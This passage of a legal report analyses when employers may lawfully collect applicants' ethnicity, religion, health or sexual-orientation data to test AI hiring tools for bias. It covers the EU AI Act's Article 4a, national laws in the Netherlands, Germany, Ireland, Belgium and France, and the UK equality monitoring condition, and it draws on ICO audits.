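| Restore "strictly necessary" for everyone who relies on the article | Met in both paragraphs |
| Limit paragraph 2 to the kinds of bias that Article 10(2) covers | Met: paragraph 2 repeats the list |
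| Outside high-risk systems, allow the use of sensitive data only where the risk is sufficiently serious | Partly met: the bias must be likely to cause one of the listed harms, but the text sets no separate threshold of seriousness |
| Give examples of systems outside the high-risk category | Met with one example, tools that assess applications for permits and licences |
| Replace the unclear "may" in paragraph 2 and say whether it extends the duty to test | Partly met: "may" remains, but a new sentence rules out a duty |

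The dispute about "may" has the greatest practical effect on employers. In the draft, paragraph 1 "may apply" to deployers and to other systems, which left it unclear whether this was a permission, a duty or neither. The EDPB and EDPS suggested "shall also apply" if the legislators wanted to extend the duty, but the legislators chose a permission. This is clear enough for Article 9, but it means employers have to find their Article 6 basis elsewhere.

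The lack of a seriousness threshold matters for systems outside the high-risk category, such as the matching algorithm of the dating app Breeze. Van Bekkum used Breeze as an example of a company that Article 10(5) would not have helped, because Annex III does not list dating apps. Paragraph 2 now covers Breeze, which would have to show that bias in its matches is likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination.

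### Who supervises

Data protection authorities are the main supervisors of a bias test under Article 4a, as the EDPB and EDPS stressed in their opinion. An applicant who thinks an employer has misused an answer about their religion can therefore complain to the national authority, as with any other breach of the GDPR.

Market surveillance authorities supervise compliance with the AI Act itself. Member states are still setting up this system, and their representatives reported on the appointment of these authorities at the AI Board on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The Commission's AI Office generally supervises the vendor instead if one company, or companies in the same group, develop both a hiring tool and the general-purpose AI model it is built on. An unrelated employer that buys the tool remains under national supervision.

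The amended Article 77 lets equality bodies and other public bodies that enforce fundamental rights request information and documentation under the Act from the market surveillance authority. The authority must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. An employer should assume that its written reasons under condition (f), and possibly its results, could reach such a body. It is unclear whether condition (d) would keep the body from seeing the file itself, but selection rates will usually be enough for its purposes.

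Paragraph 2 lets employers choose whether to test, so the prospect of disclosure may discourage some from doing so. But an employer that has tested its tool and corrected a gap will be in a better position before an equality body than one that cannot say how its tool treats minorities.

### The joint guidelines

By early December 2026, the Commission and the EDPB had not published their joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act, even in draft. The Commission is preparing them under Article 96 of the AI Act, according to CADE's *EU to clarifies AI and GDPR interplay*. The work has fallen behind schedule. In November 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor expected the guidelines in early 2026 (Andrews, 2025, *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). In March 2026 an EU official promised a draft for consultation within months and said it would not wait for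 the pending amendments (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*).

There is little indication of what the guidelines will say about bias. Slides from a June 2026 conference session, *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* (Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia), list bias detection among the topics, along with transparency, risk assessment and responsibility along the supply chain. Pažereckaitė works for the EDPB. According to the IAPP's account of the session, the Board recognises the importance of detecting bias but has to apply the GDPR's strict conditions for sensitive data. Geering, a privacy officer at the education software company Blackboard, thought the balance was not quite right yet.

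Employers would benefit most from knowing whether a processor counts as another party under condition (d). Guidance on retention periods and on how condition (d) fits with trusted third parties would also help. The rules may change again in the meantime, because negotiations on the GDPR part of the Digital Omnibus continue, and Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, expects further changes to the relationship between the GDPR and the AI Act.

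Employers may have to wait for an answer. The EDPB took a year to finalise its draft guidelines on the DSA, and just over two years to finalise those on legitimate interests. At that pace, even a draft published this winter might not be final when the vendors' duties begin in December 2027.

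## Authorisations in the national laws of EU member states

Article 4a authorises bias tests of AI tools in every member state, but it doesn't cover employers whose recruiters read every CV themselves or whose software is a simple fixed filter. Those employers still need a national law that authorises their tests. National law also determines whether tests that employers ran before 27 July 2026 were lawful, and it can add conditions to the tests that Article 4a permits.

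### How to find and read a national authorisation

The first place to look is the act that implemented the GDPR in the country concerned. Legislators often mark the provisions that rest on the substantial public interest exception. In the English translation of the Dutch act on Legislationline, these provisions open with "In view of Article 9(2)(g) of the Regulation". If the implementation act has nothing suitable, the authorisation may be in an equality or employment statute, or in a decree. Article 88(3) of the GDPR requires member states to notify the Commission of their special rules on employment data, so those notifications are worth checking too.

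An employer that finds a candidate should ask four things about it:

1. Which data does it cover? A provision on ethnic origin is no use for testing religious or disability bias, and it may allow only certain facts about origin, such as country of birth.
2. For which purpose? Permission to favour a disadvantaged group does not include permission to measure how a tool treats that group.
3. Who may rely on it? Many provisions cover only public bodies, and a provision on employees may leave out applicants.
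4. Which safeguards does it contain? If it has no rules on access, re-use and deletion, a court may disregard it.

The Dutch government asked for similar precision in the explanatory memorandum to its act, published by Officiële bekendmakingen. It noted that a general description of a public authority's task is not always enough to justify the processing.

| Country | Main provision | Private employers | Could the example employer have tested for ethnic bias before Article 4a? |
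|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Article 25 of the GDPR implementation act: ethnic data for positive action | Covered | No, unless one stretches the purpose |
| Germany | Section 22 of the Federal Data Protection Act: any substantial public interest | Covered | Arguable, but risky |
| Ireland | Section 51 of the Data Protection Act 2018: power to make regulations | Only if a regulation covers them | No |
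| Belgium | Article 8 of the Act of 30 July 2018: list of three purposes | Not covered | No |
| France | No provision for ethnic bias tests, and a constitutional limit on ethnic statistics | Not covered | No |

The German, Irish, Belgian and French rules described here are those in force in early 2025. National laws change often, so an employer should check the current text before relying on them.

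### The Netherlands: ethnic data for positive action

Article 25 of the Dutch act comes closest to the subject of this report. It lifts the ban on processing ethnic data if an employer, or anyone else, wants to give members of an ethnic or cultural minority a preferential position in order to eliminate or reduce actual disadvantages. The processing must be necessary for that aim, and the person must not have objected in writing. The data may concern only the country of birth of the person, their parents or their grandparents, or other criteria laid down by law. The condition on objections is easier for an employer to meet than explicit consent, because it requires no action from applicants.

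The provision suits an employer that wants to invite every qualified applicant of Moroccan descent to an interview, if equality law allows such a scheme. But the example employer wants to compare selection rates, which gives nobody a preferential position. Correcting the tool afterwards doesn't either, since it only removes a disadvantage.

Article 25 requires "actual disadvantages", which an employer can hardly show without measuring them, so the permission to act might include permission to measure first. But courts read exceptions to the ban narrowly, and this broader reading would let any employer collect ethnic data by promising to help minorities later. An employer with a genuine positive action scheme was better placed because it might already hold the data, but it would still have needed to justify using them for a new purpose.

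The limit to country of birth also causes a practical problem. Country-of-birth data identify an applicant whose grandparents came from Morocco, but not a Roma applicant whose family has lived in the Netherlands for generations.

The Dutch act is even less useful for the other characteristics. It allows the use of data on religion for spiritual counselling. It lets employers use health data to handle benefits and sick employees' return to work, but not to test for bias. It has no specific provision on sexual orientation. The exception for research and statistics in Article 24 applies only if the research serves a public interest and asking for explicit consent is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An employer that can ask about ethnicity on its application form can also add a consent box, so it would struggle to meet the second condition, even though the consent might be invalid.

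These gaps exist because Article 25 carries over a rule from before the GDPR, when few people worried about biased hiring software. According to the explanatory memorandum, the government aimed for a policy-neutral implementation and kept only the national exceptions that already existed.

Parliament did not fill the gap when it amended the law in 2026. The *Verzamelwet gegevensbescherming* (Staatsblad, 2026), the amending act of 10 June, adds exceptions for accountants who carry out legally required audits and for temporary advisory committees, but none for testing algorithms, and it leaves Article 25 unchanged. Most of the act has applied since 1 September (Staatsblad, 2026), but the exception for accountants has not yet taken effect. When it does, it will not cover bias audits that employers commission voluntarily.

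One amendment affects hiring disputes by adding the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which dealt with the dating app Breeze, to the bodies that may use special category data where necessary for their legal duties. When a rejected applicant complains, the Institute can now rely on this provision to examine data on ethnicity. The provision does not authorise the employer to collect such data in advance.

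Dutch employers have also been able to learn about the composition of their staff through the Cultural Diversity Barometer, which the government described in 2021 in answers to parliamentary questions, published by Officiële bekendmakingen. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplies figures on the distribution of migration backgrounds in a group of at least 250 people, such as a department or a salary scale, without the employer having to record anyone's background.

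The same method could in principle test a hiring tool. Over three rounds, the example tool shortlists 306 applicants and rejects 774. If the office reported that 11.8% of those shortlisted and 18.6% of those rejected were of Moroccan descent, the employer could work out that the tool selected 36 of 180 applicants of Moroccan descent (20%) and 270 of the other 900 (30%). A single round would not be enough, because the shortlist would have only 102 people. But the government designed the Barometer for workforces, and it is unclear whether the office would accept files on applicants or divide migration backgrounds finely enough. If it did both, a Dutch employer would find it much harder to argue that it had to collect the data itself.

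Many Dutch employers ask their staff to provide diversity data voluntarily. Moerel, a law professor and practising lawyer, writes that this is generally accepted in the Netherlands, and cites *Meten is weten*, a guide by the country's Social and Economic Council (SER). In *Discriminatie op de werkvloer*, a guest article for the Future of Privacy Forum, Moerel (2023) found that most member states had not created a specific legal basis for monitoring ethnicity, and concluded that explicit consent was the only practical option. Moerel was writing mainly about employees. Applicants depend on the employer's goodwill at least as much, and refusals probably distort the data more among people the employer has just rejected.

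### Germany and Ireland: general provisions

Section 22 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act is much broader. Since an amendment in 2019, private companies as well as public bodies may process special category data where this is "urgently necessary" for reasons of substantial public interest and the controller's interests outweigh those of the person concerned. The section covers ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. It requires appropriate and specific safeguards and lists examples, including access restrictions, pseudonymisation, encryption and logs that show who entered or changed the data.

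The example employer could have argued that Section 22 of the German Federal Data Protection Act allowed its processing. Equality in hiring is a substantial public interest, and the employer could have adopted every safeguard the section lists. But the German legislators mostly repeated Article 9(2)(g) without deciding which interests qualify. The employer would have had to decide that itself, which defeats the purpose of requiring a law. Section 22 would probably also fail under the Spanish constitutional court's reasoning, because it specifies no purpose and leaves the choice of safeguards to the controller.

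The Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on employee data rules in the German state of Hesse (C-34/21) adds to the doubt. The Court held that a national provision does not count as a "more specific" rule under Article 88 if it merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions. The case did not concern Article 9(2)(g), and no court seems to have applied the same reasoning to section 22. Still, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found no suitable national law in 2023, so they evidently did not consider section 22 sufficient. An employer that relied on it before July 2026 took a real risk.

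Germany has a separate rule for employment, Section 26(3) of the Federal Data Protection Act, which allows the processing of special category data when necessary to exercise rights or fulfil duties under employment law. Applicants count as employees for this purpose. The rule is based on the employment exception in Article 9(2)(b) of the GDPR, so using it for fairness in hiring depends on the weak argument that a ban on discrimination implies a power to collect data.

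In Ireland, section 51 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets ministers make regulations that authorise processing for reasons of substantial public interest. The section does not itself authorise employers to process data, so an employer needs a regulation that covers its test. There does not seem to be one for bias tests in private hiring. In discussing the draft AI Act, the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran considered the GDPR basis for bias monitoring unclear and cited no Irish provision that would settle the matter.

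A public employer in Ireland had a slightly better argument. Section 49 of the Irish act covers processing that is necessary and proportionate for a function conferred by law, and a separate statute obliges public bodies to have regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. But that duty, like Finland's duty to assess equality, does not mention collecting data on anyone's ethnicity.

### Belgium and France: closed doors

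Belgium's legislature, unlike Germany's, specified which purposes qualify. Article 8 of the Act of 30 July 2018 lists three: the work of human rights organisations authorised by royal decree, the work of a foundation for missing and sexually exploited children, and the treatment of sexual offenders by specialised associations. None of these covers employers. Another statute could add a purpose, but none seems to cover bias tests by employers. A human rights organisation could in theory obtain authorisation to study hiring tools, but that would not entitle the employer to keep the data.

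In France, the obstacle is constitutional. In November 2007 the Constitutional Council struck down a provision that would have allowed studies on the diversity of people's origins. The Council objected mainly on procedural grounds, but added that such studies may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. It based this limit on Article 1 of the constitution, which guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. Researchers therefore use facts such as nationality at birth or parents' country of birth.

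France's data protection authority, the CNIL, leaves some room for workplace diversity surveys. In 2012 it published a guide for employers with the country's equality body, the Defender of Rights, and in 2024 it consulted on a draft recommendation that favours optional, anonymous surveys. An employer could run an anonymous survey that asks applicants where their parents were born and whether they received an interview. If the answers really were anonymous, the employer would process no ethnic data on identifiable people. But it could not check the answers against the tool's actual decisions or correct for applicants who did not reply.

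Moerel quotes *European Roma Rights Centre v. Greece* (2004), a decision relevant to countries with such limits. The Greek government had cited constitutional obstacles to explain why it could not estimate the size of the Roma population. The European Committee of Social Rights, which supervises a Council of Europe treaty on social rights, answered that the authorities must then find other ways to assess the problem. The decision addresses governments, so it gives employers no right to collect data, but it weakens the idea that a constitutional limit is reason enough not to assess the problem.

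### What national law can still add

A national law could let employers check human recruiters' decisions for bias, which would also let them compare hiring software with the recruiters it replaced. Without such a law, an employer may be able to measure ethnic bias in its software but have no lawful way to find out whether its recruiters did better.

A national duty to test could also give the employer a legal obligation as its Article 6 basis. According to the Dutch government's explanatory memorandum, a legal duty need not explicitly require the processing of particular data. A broadly worded duty can be enough if the organisation cannot reasonably fulfil it without the data, although the organisation then bears more responsibility for judging what is necessary. A Dutch employer might therefore rely on its duty not to discriminate to satisfy Article 6, but not Article 9.

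Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt more specific rules on employment data, by law or by collective agreement, and mentions recruitment and "equality and diversity in the workplace". A country could use it to specify how employers ask about ethnicity or how soon they must delete the answers. Such rules must contain specific measures to protect people's dignity and rights, and under *MK v K GmbH* they cannot relax the conditions of Article 9.

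Employers may also need the consent of their works council, the elected body that represents employees. In Germany, section 94 of the Works Constitution Act requires this consent for staff questionnaires, including the forms that applicants fill in. If the employer and the works council cannot agree on a question about ethnicity, a conciliation board decides. The Dutch Works Councils Act requires consent for company rules on recruitment policy and on the data of people who work in the business. A one-off test on applicants may not need consent, because applicants do not yet work there, but a standing testing policy probably would. Legislators can also make works council involvement a condition of lawful processing. Under the Dutch GDPR act, for example, employers may use criminal records data about their own staff only under rules adopted through the works council procedure.

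Article 9(4) lets member states impose further conditions, including limitations, on the processing of genetic, biometric and health data. Belgium uses it to require controllers to designate which categories of people have access to such data and to bind those people to confidentiality. The Dutch amending act of 2026 makes Article 9(4) the express basis for the strict limits on genetic data. The rules on health data matter most for hiring tests because they affect data on disability. The Dutch Medical Examinations Act, for instance, restricts what employers may ask applicants about their health.

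### Whether a stricter national rule can block Article 4a

No court or data protection authority seems to have decided this, and the answer probably depends on the characteristic the employer wants to test.

For disability, national law probably prevails. The conditions in Article 4a apply "in addition to" the GDPR (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 4a*), and Article 9(4) of the GDPR allows member states to restrict health questions in recruitment. An employer that wants to test for disability bias should therefore follow the stricter rule, even if the test then covers only ethnicity and religion.

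Article 9(4) does not let member states add restrictions on processing data about ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, so a national restriction needs another justification. In France, for example, the Labour Code allows employers to ask applicants for information only to assess their ability to do the job. Read literally, this rules out asking about ethnic origin for a bias test, however carefully the employer protects the answers.

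Three arguments favour the French rule. Article 88 of the GDPR allows member states to set more specific rules on recruitment. Article 2(11) of the AI Act preserves national laws that better protect workers when employers use AI. Article 4a(2) creates no duty to test, so an employer can obey both laws by not testing.

The arguments on the other side seem somewhat stronger where the national rule amounts to a complete ban. EU regulations take precedence over conflicting national law, and according to recital 1 of the AI Act, member states may not restrict the use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. It is doubtful that Article 2(11) authorises such a ban. It refers to workers, and job applicants may not be workers. It also protects only rules more favourable to workers, and a rule that keeps applicants' ethnicity private but leaves discrimination undetected is not clearly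 more favourable. The original Article 2(7) supported the same side, because it left the GDPR unaffected except for Article 10(5), the forerunner of Article 4a. In recital 4 of the 2026 regulation, the European Parliament and Council also ask the Commission and national authorities to avoid inconsistent interpretation and enforcement, though this concerns supervision more than the content of national laws.

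From December 2027, vendors must examine their data for bias, so they will no longer be able to avoid the conflict by not testing. A court would then have more reason to set aside a national ban that prevented a vendor from meeting this duty.

A constitutional limit would be the hardest case, because the Court of Justice holds that EU law takes precedence even over national constitutions, while the French Constitutional Council makes an exception for principles inherent in France's constitutional identity. It is unclear whether the limit on ethnic statistics is such a principle. The two courts might not need to disagree, because a bias test that uses parents' country of birth could meet the French limit and still give the employer much of the information it wants.

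National rules that only regulate how the test is carried out are less likely to conflict with Article 4a. An employer can obtain a works council's consent, restrict access further or delete the data earlier and still carry out the test, and it should comply with such rules in any case. Where national law seems to forbid the question itself, it is safer to ask the data protection authority before collecting any answers, because the employer could be fined for breaching national law before the Court of Justice settles which rule prevails.

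## The United Kingdom's equality of opportunity condition

The equality of opportunity condition in the *Data Protection Act 2018* lets British employers record applicants' ethnicity to check whether they treat ethnic groups equally. Employers in France and Belgium still have no national law that allows this. The condition also covers religion, health and sexual orientation, and it applies whether software or a recruiter makes the selection. Parliament passed the Act while the United Kingdom was an EU member and needed national rules to supplement the GDPR. After leaving the EU, the country kept the regulation as domestic law under the name UK GDPR. Article 4a of the AI Act came too late to be part of that law, so an employer in Leeds hiring for jobs in Leeds has to rely on the 2018 Act.

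### A closed list of public interests

Germany left controllers to work out which public interests are substantial, but the British Parliament drew up a list. Under section 10 of the Data Protection Act (*General processing*, 2018), an organisation's processing must meet a condition in Part 2 of Schedule 1 to have the basis in UK law that Article 9(2)(g) requires. The 23 conditions range from fraud prevention to anti-doping in sport. An organisation whose purpose fits none of them cannot use the exception.

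According to the ICO's *What are the substantial public interest conditions?*, eleven of the conditions require an organisation to show that its own processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, and thirteen require it to explain why it cannot ask people for explicit consent. Paragraph 8, the equality monitoring condition, requires neither. The ICO treats the public interest in equality as built into the condition, so an employer only has to show that its processing fits the wording.

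Ministers can add or vary conditions by regulation if Parliament approves. They could add one for correcting biased AI, but the ICO's list contains no such condition. They can remove only conditions that earlier regulations added, so abolishing paragraph 8 would require a new act.

The Data Protection Act 1998 allowed ethnic monitoring in nearly the same terms as paragraph 8, at a time when employers did it with paper questionnaires. That probably explains why the condition works well for measuring equality but poorly for correcting bias in software.

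### Four kinds of data and four comparisons

Paragraph 8 matches each kind of data with the groups that an organisation may compare.

| Data | Groups |
|---|---|
| Data revealing racial or ethnic origin | People of different racial or ethnic origins |
| Data revealing religious or philosophical beliefs | People holding different beliefs |
| Data concerning health | People with different states of physical or mental health |
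| Data concerning sexual orientation | People of different sexual orientation |

An employer may therefore use applicants' ethnicity, but not their health data, to compare ethnic groups. Comparing groups defined by combined characteristics should not cause difficulty, because an employer that compares Muslim women with other women is still comparing people of different beliefs.

The list leaves out political opinions, trade union membership, genetic and biometric data, and data on a person's sex life. Leaving out union membership matters most in hiring, because British law forbids employers to refuse someone a job for belonging to a union. The omission is probably deliberate, since paragraph 20 of the same schedule, on insurance, names union membership. Northern Ireland law also bans discrimination based on political opinion, and employers there cannot use paragraph 8 to test for that either.

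An employer cannot rely on paragraph 10, on preventing or detecting unlawful acts, to test for bias against union members. That condition applies only if asking for consent would prejudice the purpose. Asking might alert a suspected thief to an investigation, for example, but asking applicants would not prejudice a bias test. The employer would therefore need explicit consent, despite its weaknesses in hiring.

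The groups also don't match some protected characteristics well. In its AI guidance, *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, the ICO points out that data on gender reassignment may be health data, and that a civil partnership may indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. An employer checking whether its tool disadvantages transgender applicants would have to describe them as people with a different state of health. This is legally possible, but many of those applicants would object to the description.

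### What counts as monitoring

The processing must be necessary for "identifying or keeping under review the existence or absence of equality" between the groups, with a view to enabling the organisation or others to promote or maintain that equality. Each part of this wording affects what an employer can do:

- "Identifying" covers a single test, for instance before the employer starts using a new tool. "Keeping under review" covers repeated tests for as long as the tool is in use.
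- "Existence or absence" means that the employer needs no prior suspicion, and that a test which finds no gap is as lawful as one which finds a large one.
- "Opportunity or treatment" covers the employer's whole selection process. Comparing how the tool scores otherwise identical applications tests treatment, and comparing selection rates comes closer to testing opportunity.
- "With a view to" requires the employer to have equality as its aim. A company that collected the data only to describe its applicants to advertisers would fail here.

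Paragraph 8 does not mention AI, providers or deployers. An employer can use it to examine a fixed filter that rejects everyone without a driving licence, or the decisions of recruiters who read every CV. A vendor that acts as controller can use it to test its product. The paragraph also does not require organisations to be monitoring their own decisions, so an independent auditor could probably rely on it too.

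The processing must be "necessary", rather than "strictly necessary" as under Article 4a. The employer does not have to show that synthetic or anonymised data would fail, but it must still collect no more than it needs. In the ICO's example of a lawful test, an organisation wants to know whether its CV-scoring tool disadvantages applicants of certain faiths. Previous occupations could act as proxies for religion, because some religious groups were historically excluded from particular professions. The organisation asks only a sample of applicants about their beliefs, then compares the tool's outcomes and prediction errors between religious groups. The ICO accepts paragraph 8 as the condition for this processing.

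### The three exclusions

Paragraph 8 does not apply if the organisation processes the data for measures or decisions about a particular person, so an employer may not look up an applicant's answer on ethnicity when choosing whom to interview, even to help that applicant. British equality law lets an employer prefer a candidate from an under-represented group over an equally qualified one in some circumstances, but the employer could not use its monitoring file to find out the candidate's ethnicity for this purpose.

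The exclusion also restricts what the employer can do for people the tool has already rejected. Suppose a test shows that the tool wrongly turned down applicants of Pakistani descent. If the employer used its ethnicity data to find those applicants and invite them to interview, that would be a measure about each of them, which the exclusion covers. It can instead ask recruiters to reread all the rejected applications, or run them all through a corrected version of the tool, because neither requires knowing anyone's ethnicity.

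The condition also excludes processing likely to cause substantial damage or substantial distress to an individual. The Act defines neither term, but the wording refers to a single individual, so benefits to everyone else cannot make up for serious harm to one applicant. Mild annoyance at a question on a form would not be enough. The risk is greater in a round with eight applicants for a post in a small town, where a manager who saw the results could work out which candidate was gay. An employer can reduce the risk by leaving such rounds out of the test or by reporting them only together with others.

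The last exclusion lets a person send an organisation written notice to stop processing their data within a reasonable period. Once that period ends, the condition no longer covers the data unless the person withdraws the notice. The applicant doesn't have to give reasons, and the employer cannot continue by arguing that its interests outweigh the applicant's, as it sometimes can under the GDPR's general right to object. The main practical difference from consent is that the employer can rely on the condition if the applicant says nothing.

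An employer that replaces names with candidate numbers must therefore be able to trace each number back to a person for as long as it holds individual answers. Once it holds only totals, such as 36 applicants selected out of 180, it has no personal records left to remove.

### The appropriate policy document

The employer must also have an "appropriate policy document" in place when it processes the data. Writing one after collecting the answers does not repair the earlier breach. Under Part 4 of Schedule 1 to the *Data Protection Act 2018*, the document must explain how the organisation complies with the data protection principles in Article 5 of the UK GDPR when it relies on the condition. It must also explain the organisation's policies on keeping and erasing the data, and indicate how long the organisation will probably keep them.

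The ICO says the appropriate policy document can be short and take any form, and it offers a template. It also expects the organisation to name the condition it relies on. One document can cover several conditions and purposes. An employer that has carried out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, can reuse the part on necessity and proportionality. The assessment takes much more work than the policy document. *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, calls such assessments onerous and notes that employers must carry them out both before and during the use of an AI recruitment tool.

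The employer with the CV-rating tool could write this document in about a page. It might record that applicants answer the ethnicity question themselves, that recruiters cannot open the answers, and that an analyst deletes individual answers two months after each round and keeps only totals. The employer must review the document from time to time, keep it until six months after the processing ends, and give it to the ICO free of charge on request. The employer does not have to publish it, though the ICO considers that good practice.

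The employer's general record of processing must also state the condition it relies on, its Article 6 basis, and whether it has kept and erased the data as its policy requires. If it has not, it must record why. This last requirement is useful because it exposes a common failure to delete data on schedule.

The Act sets no rules on access or encryption and no maximum retention period, which leaves more to the employer than the Spanish constitutional court would probably like. But it defines the purpose precisely, limits the data, and forbids the use that applicants have most reason to fear, so its safeguards are much stronger than those in the Spanish electoral law that the court annulled.

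### Paragraph 9 and senior positions

Paragraph 9 allows organisations to use data on ethnic origin when they look for suitable people to hold senior positions, if this is necessary to promote or maintain ethnic diversity at that level. Unlike paragraph 8, which excludes decisions about particular people, it is meant to support a search for them. A recruitment firm looking for a new finance director could note the ethnic origin of potential candidates so that its longlist is not entirely white.

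Only data on racial or ethnic origin qualify, so the firm could not do the same for disabled candidates. The organisation must be unable to obtain consent through reasonable efforts, and must not know that the person is withholding it. Not replying to a request for consent does not count as withholding it. The exclusion for substantial damage or distress also applies.

Senior positions are those of directors, company secretaries, partners and similar officers, along with managers who play a significant role in running the whole organisation or a substantial part of it. Paragraph 9 therefore does not cover most uses of CV-rating tools, such as hiring for a customer service job. It also lifts only the data protection ban, and equality law still governs how far the firm may favour a candidate because of ethnicity.

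### Testing a tool and retraining it

An employer that finds a gap will want the vendor to close it. One method is to retrain the tool on past applications labelled with applicants' ethnicity, using the labels to give some records more weight or to penalise unequal results. It is unclear whether paragraph 8 covers this use of the labels.

The ICO does not settle the matter. It says an organisation could use such a dataset to test its system and potentially to retrain it. It also says that no single condition in Article 9 is specifically about assessing and addressing discrimination in AI, so the right condition depends on the circumstances. Its example of paragraph 8 covers only testing for religious bias.

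Paragraph 8 arguably covers retraining, because its ultimate aim is to promote equality and a review that could never lead to an improvement would serve little purpose. The exclusion for individual decisions does not rule out retraining either. In discussing automated decisions, the ICO explains that retraining a model on more diverse data does not directly involve decisions about individuals.

On balance, retraining on ethnic labels seems to fall outside paragraph 8. The processing must be necessary for identifying or reviewing equality, and the review should then enable equality to be promoted, perhaps by other means. Paragraph 9, by contrast, covers processing necessary "for the purposes of promoting or maintaining diversity", so Parliament used direct wording where it wanted to authorise the promotion itself. The ICO also describes the conditions in Schedule 1 as narrowly drawn. An employer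 that wanted to retrain on ethnic labels should ask the ICO first or rely on the consent of volunteers.

| Use of the data | Does paragraph 8 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Comparing selection rates across ethnic groups | Yes |
| Finding out which features act as proxies for ethnicity | Probably, as part of identifying the inequality |
| Giving a proxy less weight, then measuring again | Yes, because only the measuring uses ethnicity data |
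| Retraining on records labelled with ethnicity | Doubtful |
| Giving the tool each applicant's ethnicity or disability as an input | No |

The third row matters most in practice, because many repairs do not need the labels. Several vendors in the ICO's 2024 audit had removed data points that disadvantaged a group or given them less weight. If a test shows that postcodes explain most of the gap, the vendor can remove them from the tool without seeing anyone's ethnicity.

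The last row concerns tools that use a characteristic to protect the people who have it. The ICO gives the example of a tool that sorts job applicants and takes account of an applicant's disability, since a tool that ignored it might misread its effects, such as a gap in employment. This may be fairer, but it uses health data to make decisions about that person. The ICO says the organisation cannot rely on the equality monitoring condition for this and would need another condition or explicit consent.

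### What the ICO found among vendors and employers

The ICO has looked at actual practice twice. For *AI tools in recruitment*, it audited vendors that had agreed to take part, reading their documents and interviewing their privacy and technical staff. The audits led to 296 recommendations, of which the companies accepted 97% in full and the rest in part.

Many vendors already tested for bias, often using the "four fifths rule" as a minimum. Under this rule, each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. A tool that selects 30% of majority applicants and 20% of minority applicants would fail, since 20 is 67% of 30. The rule comes from American employment guidelines and has no special status in British equality law, so a tool that passes it may still discriminate.

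The vendors differed more in the quality of their data than in their methods. Some guessed ethnicity from names, which the ICO rejects. The ICO praised one vendor that gave each recruiter a separate version of the tool, trained and tested only on that recruiter's applicants. This vendor also invited candidates to supply demographic details, which it used only to monitor bias. Its practice fits paragraph 8 closely, although the ICO did not say which condition the vendor relied on.

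The second study, the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, was published on 31 March 2026 and covers employers. It draws on voluntary conversations held between March 2025 and January 2026, and was not an audit or an investigation. According to its *Introduction*, the ICO contacted 37 employers, meeting 16 by video and corresponding with the other 21. The ICO found them by searching the web and reading case studies on more than ten vendors' websites, then chose a mix of sectors, vendors and stages of recruitment.

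The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* reports that most of the tools had an optional demographic question at the end of the process. Employers said they used the answers to monitor bias, not to make recruitment decisions. If that is accurate, they complied with the most important exclusion in paragraph 8, and British employers commonly use such data to monitor bias, which employers in most of the EU had no clear authorisation to do before July 2026.

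The ICO looked for employers that probably used automated tools, so the 37 employers are not a cross-section of the economy. It mostly had to rely on the employers' own accounts of what happened to the answers. It did not publish how many applicants skipped the question, which determines whether the data are useful, and it did not study outcomes for applicants.

The rest of the evidence suggests that many employers collect the answers but do little with them. In its *Key findings*, the ICO describes the employers that regularly reviewed outcomes for bias as a few outliers, and says that many had not fully considered whether their tools' results were discriminatory. This is a legal problem because Paragraph 8 covers only processing that is necessary for identifying or reviewing equality. An employer that stores answers about religion but never compares them with the tool's decisions is not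 reviewing equality, and will find it hard to justify keeping them.

The ICO now expects employers to test regularly for biased outputs. Its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) gives monthly bias reviews as an example of good practice. Monthly reviews suit an employer that receives 10,000 applications for a graduate scheme. The example employer has 60 applicants of Moroccan descent in a round, so it would have to combine several rounds before each review. It could do this without storing individual answers, by keeping running totals of applicants and selections for each group.

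The ICO also commissioned Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), which reports on four online focus groups with 33 job seekers in total. According to the ICO, participants thought that automated decisions could be more consistent and less biased than human ones, but also feared that they could introduce or perpetuate bias. The sample is too small to show how common these worries are, but the research suggests that applicants would see the point of a bias test if the employer explained it.

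### Automated decisions that use special category data

Testing a tool is lawful under paragraph 8 partly because the test is not used to make decisions about individuals. Different rules apply when the tool itself rejects applicants. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. They apply to decisions made without meaningful human involvement that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, as a job rejection probably does.

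The old Article 22 banned solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with three exceptions. The new rules allow them on almost any Article 6 basis, including legitimate interests, as long as the employer tells applicants about the decision and lets them put their case, contest the outcome and ask for a human review. Stricter rules still apply when a decision is based wholly or partly on special category data. Without the applicant's explicit consent, such a decision must be necessary for a contract with the applicant, or required or authorised by law, and the substantial public interest exception must also apply.

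Paragraph 8 cannot meet that last requirement, because it excludes decisions about particular people. An employer therefore has no easy way to let a tool reject applicants automatically while taking their ethnicity or disability into account, even if the aim is to treat them more fairly. Consent is unreliable in hiring, and the ICO thinks neither consent nor contract is likely to be an appropriate basis in most recruitment.

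Employers can fall under the stricter rule without meaning to. The ICO warns that a model may learn combinations of features that reveal a special category so closely that it is processing special category data, and that an organisation needs an Article 9 condition for this even when it is unintentional. A CV-rating tool that has learned to recognise applicants' ethnicity from their schools, languages and postcodes might be doing this. It is unclear how much a proxy must reveal to count, and no court seems to have settled the question. Testing for proxies under paragraph 8 is the best way to find out whether a tool comes close to that point.

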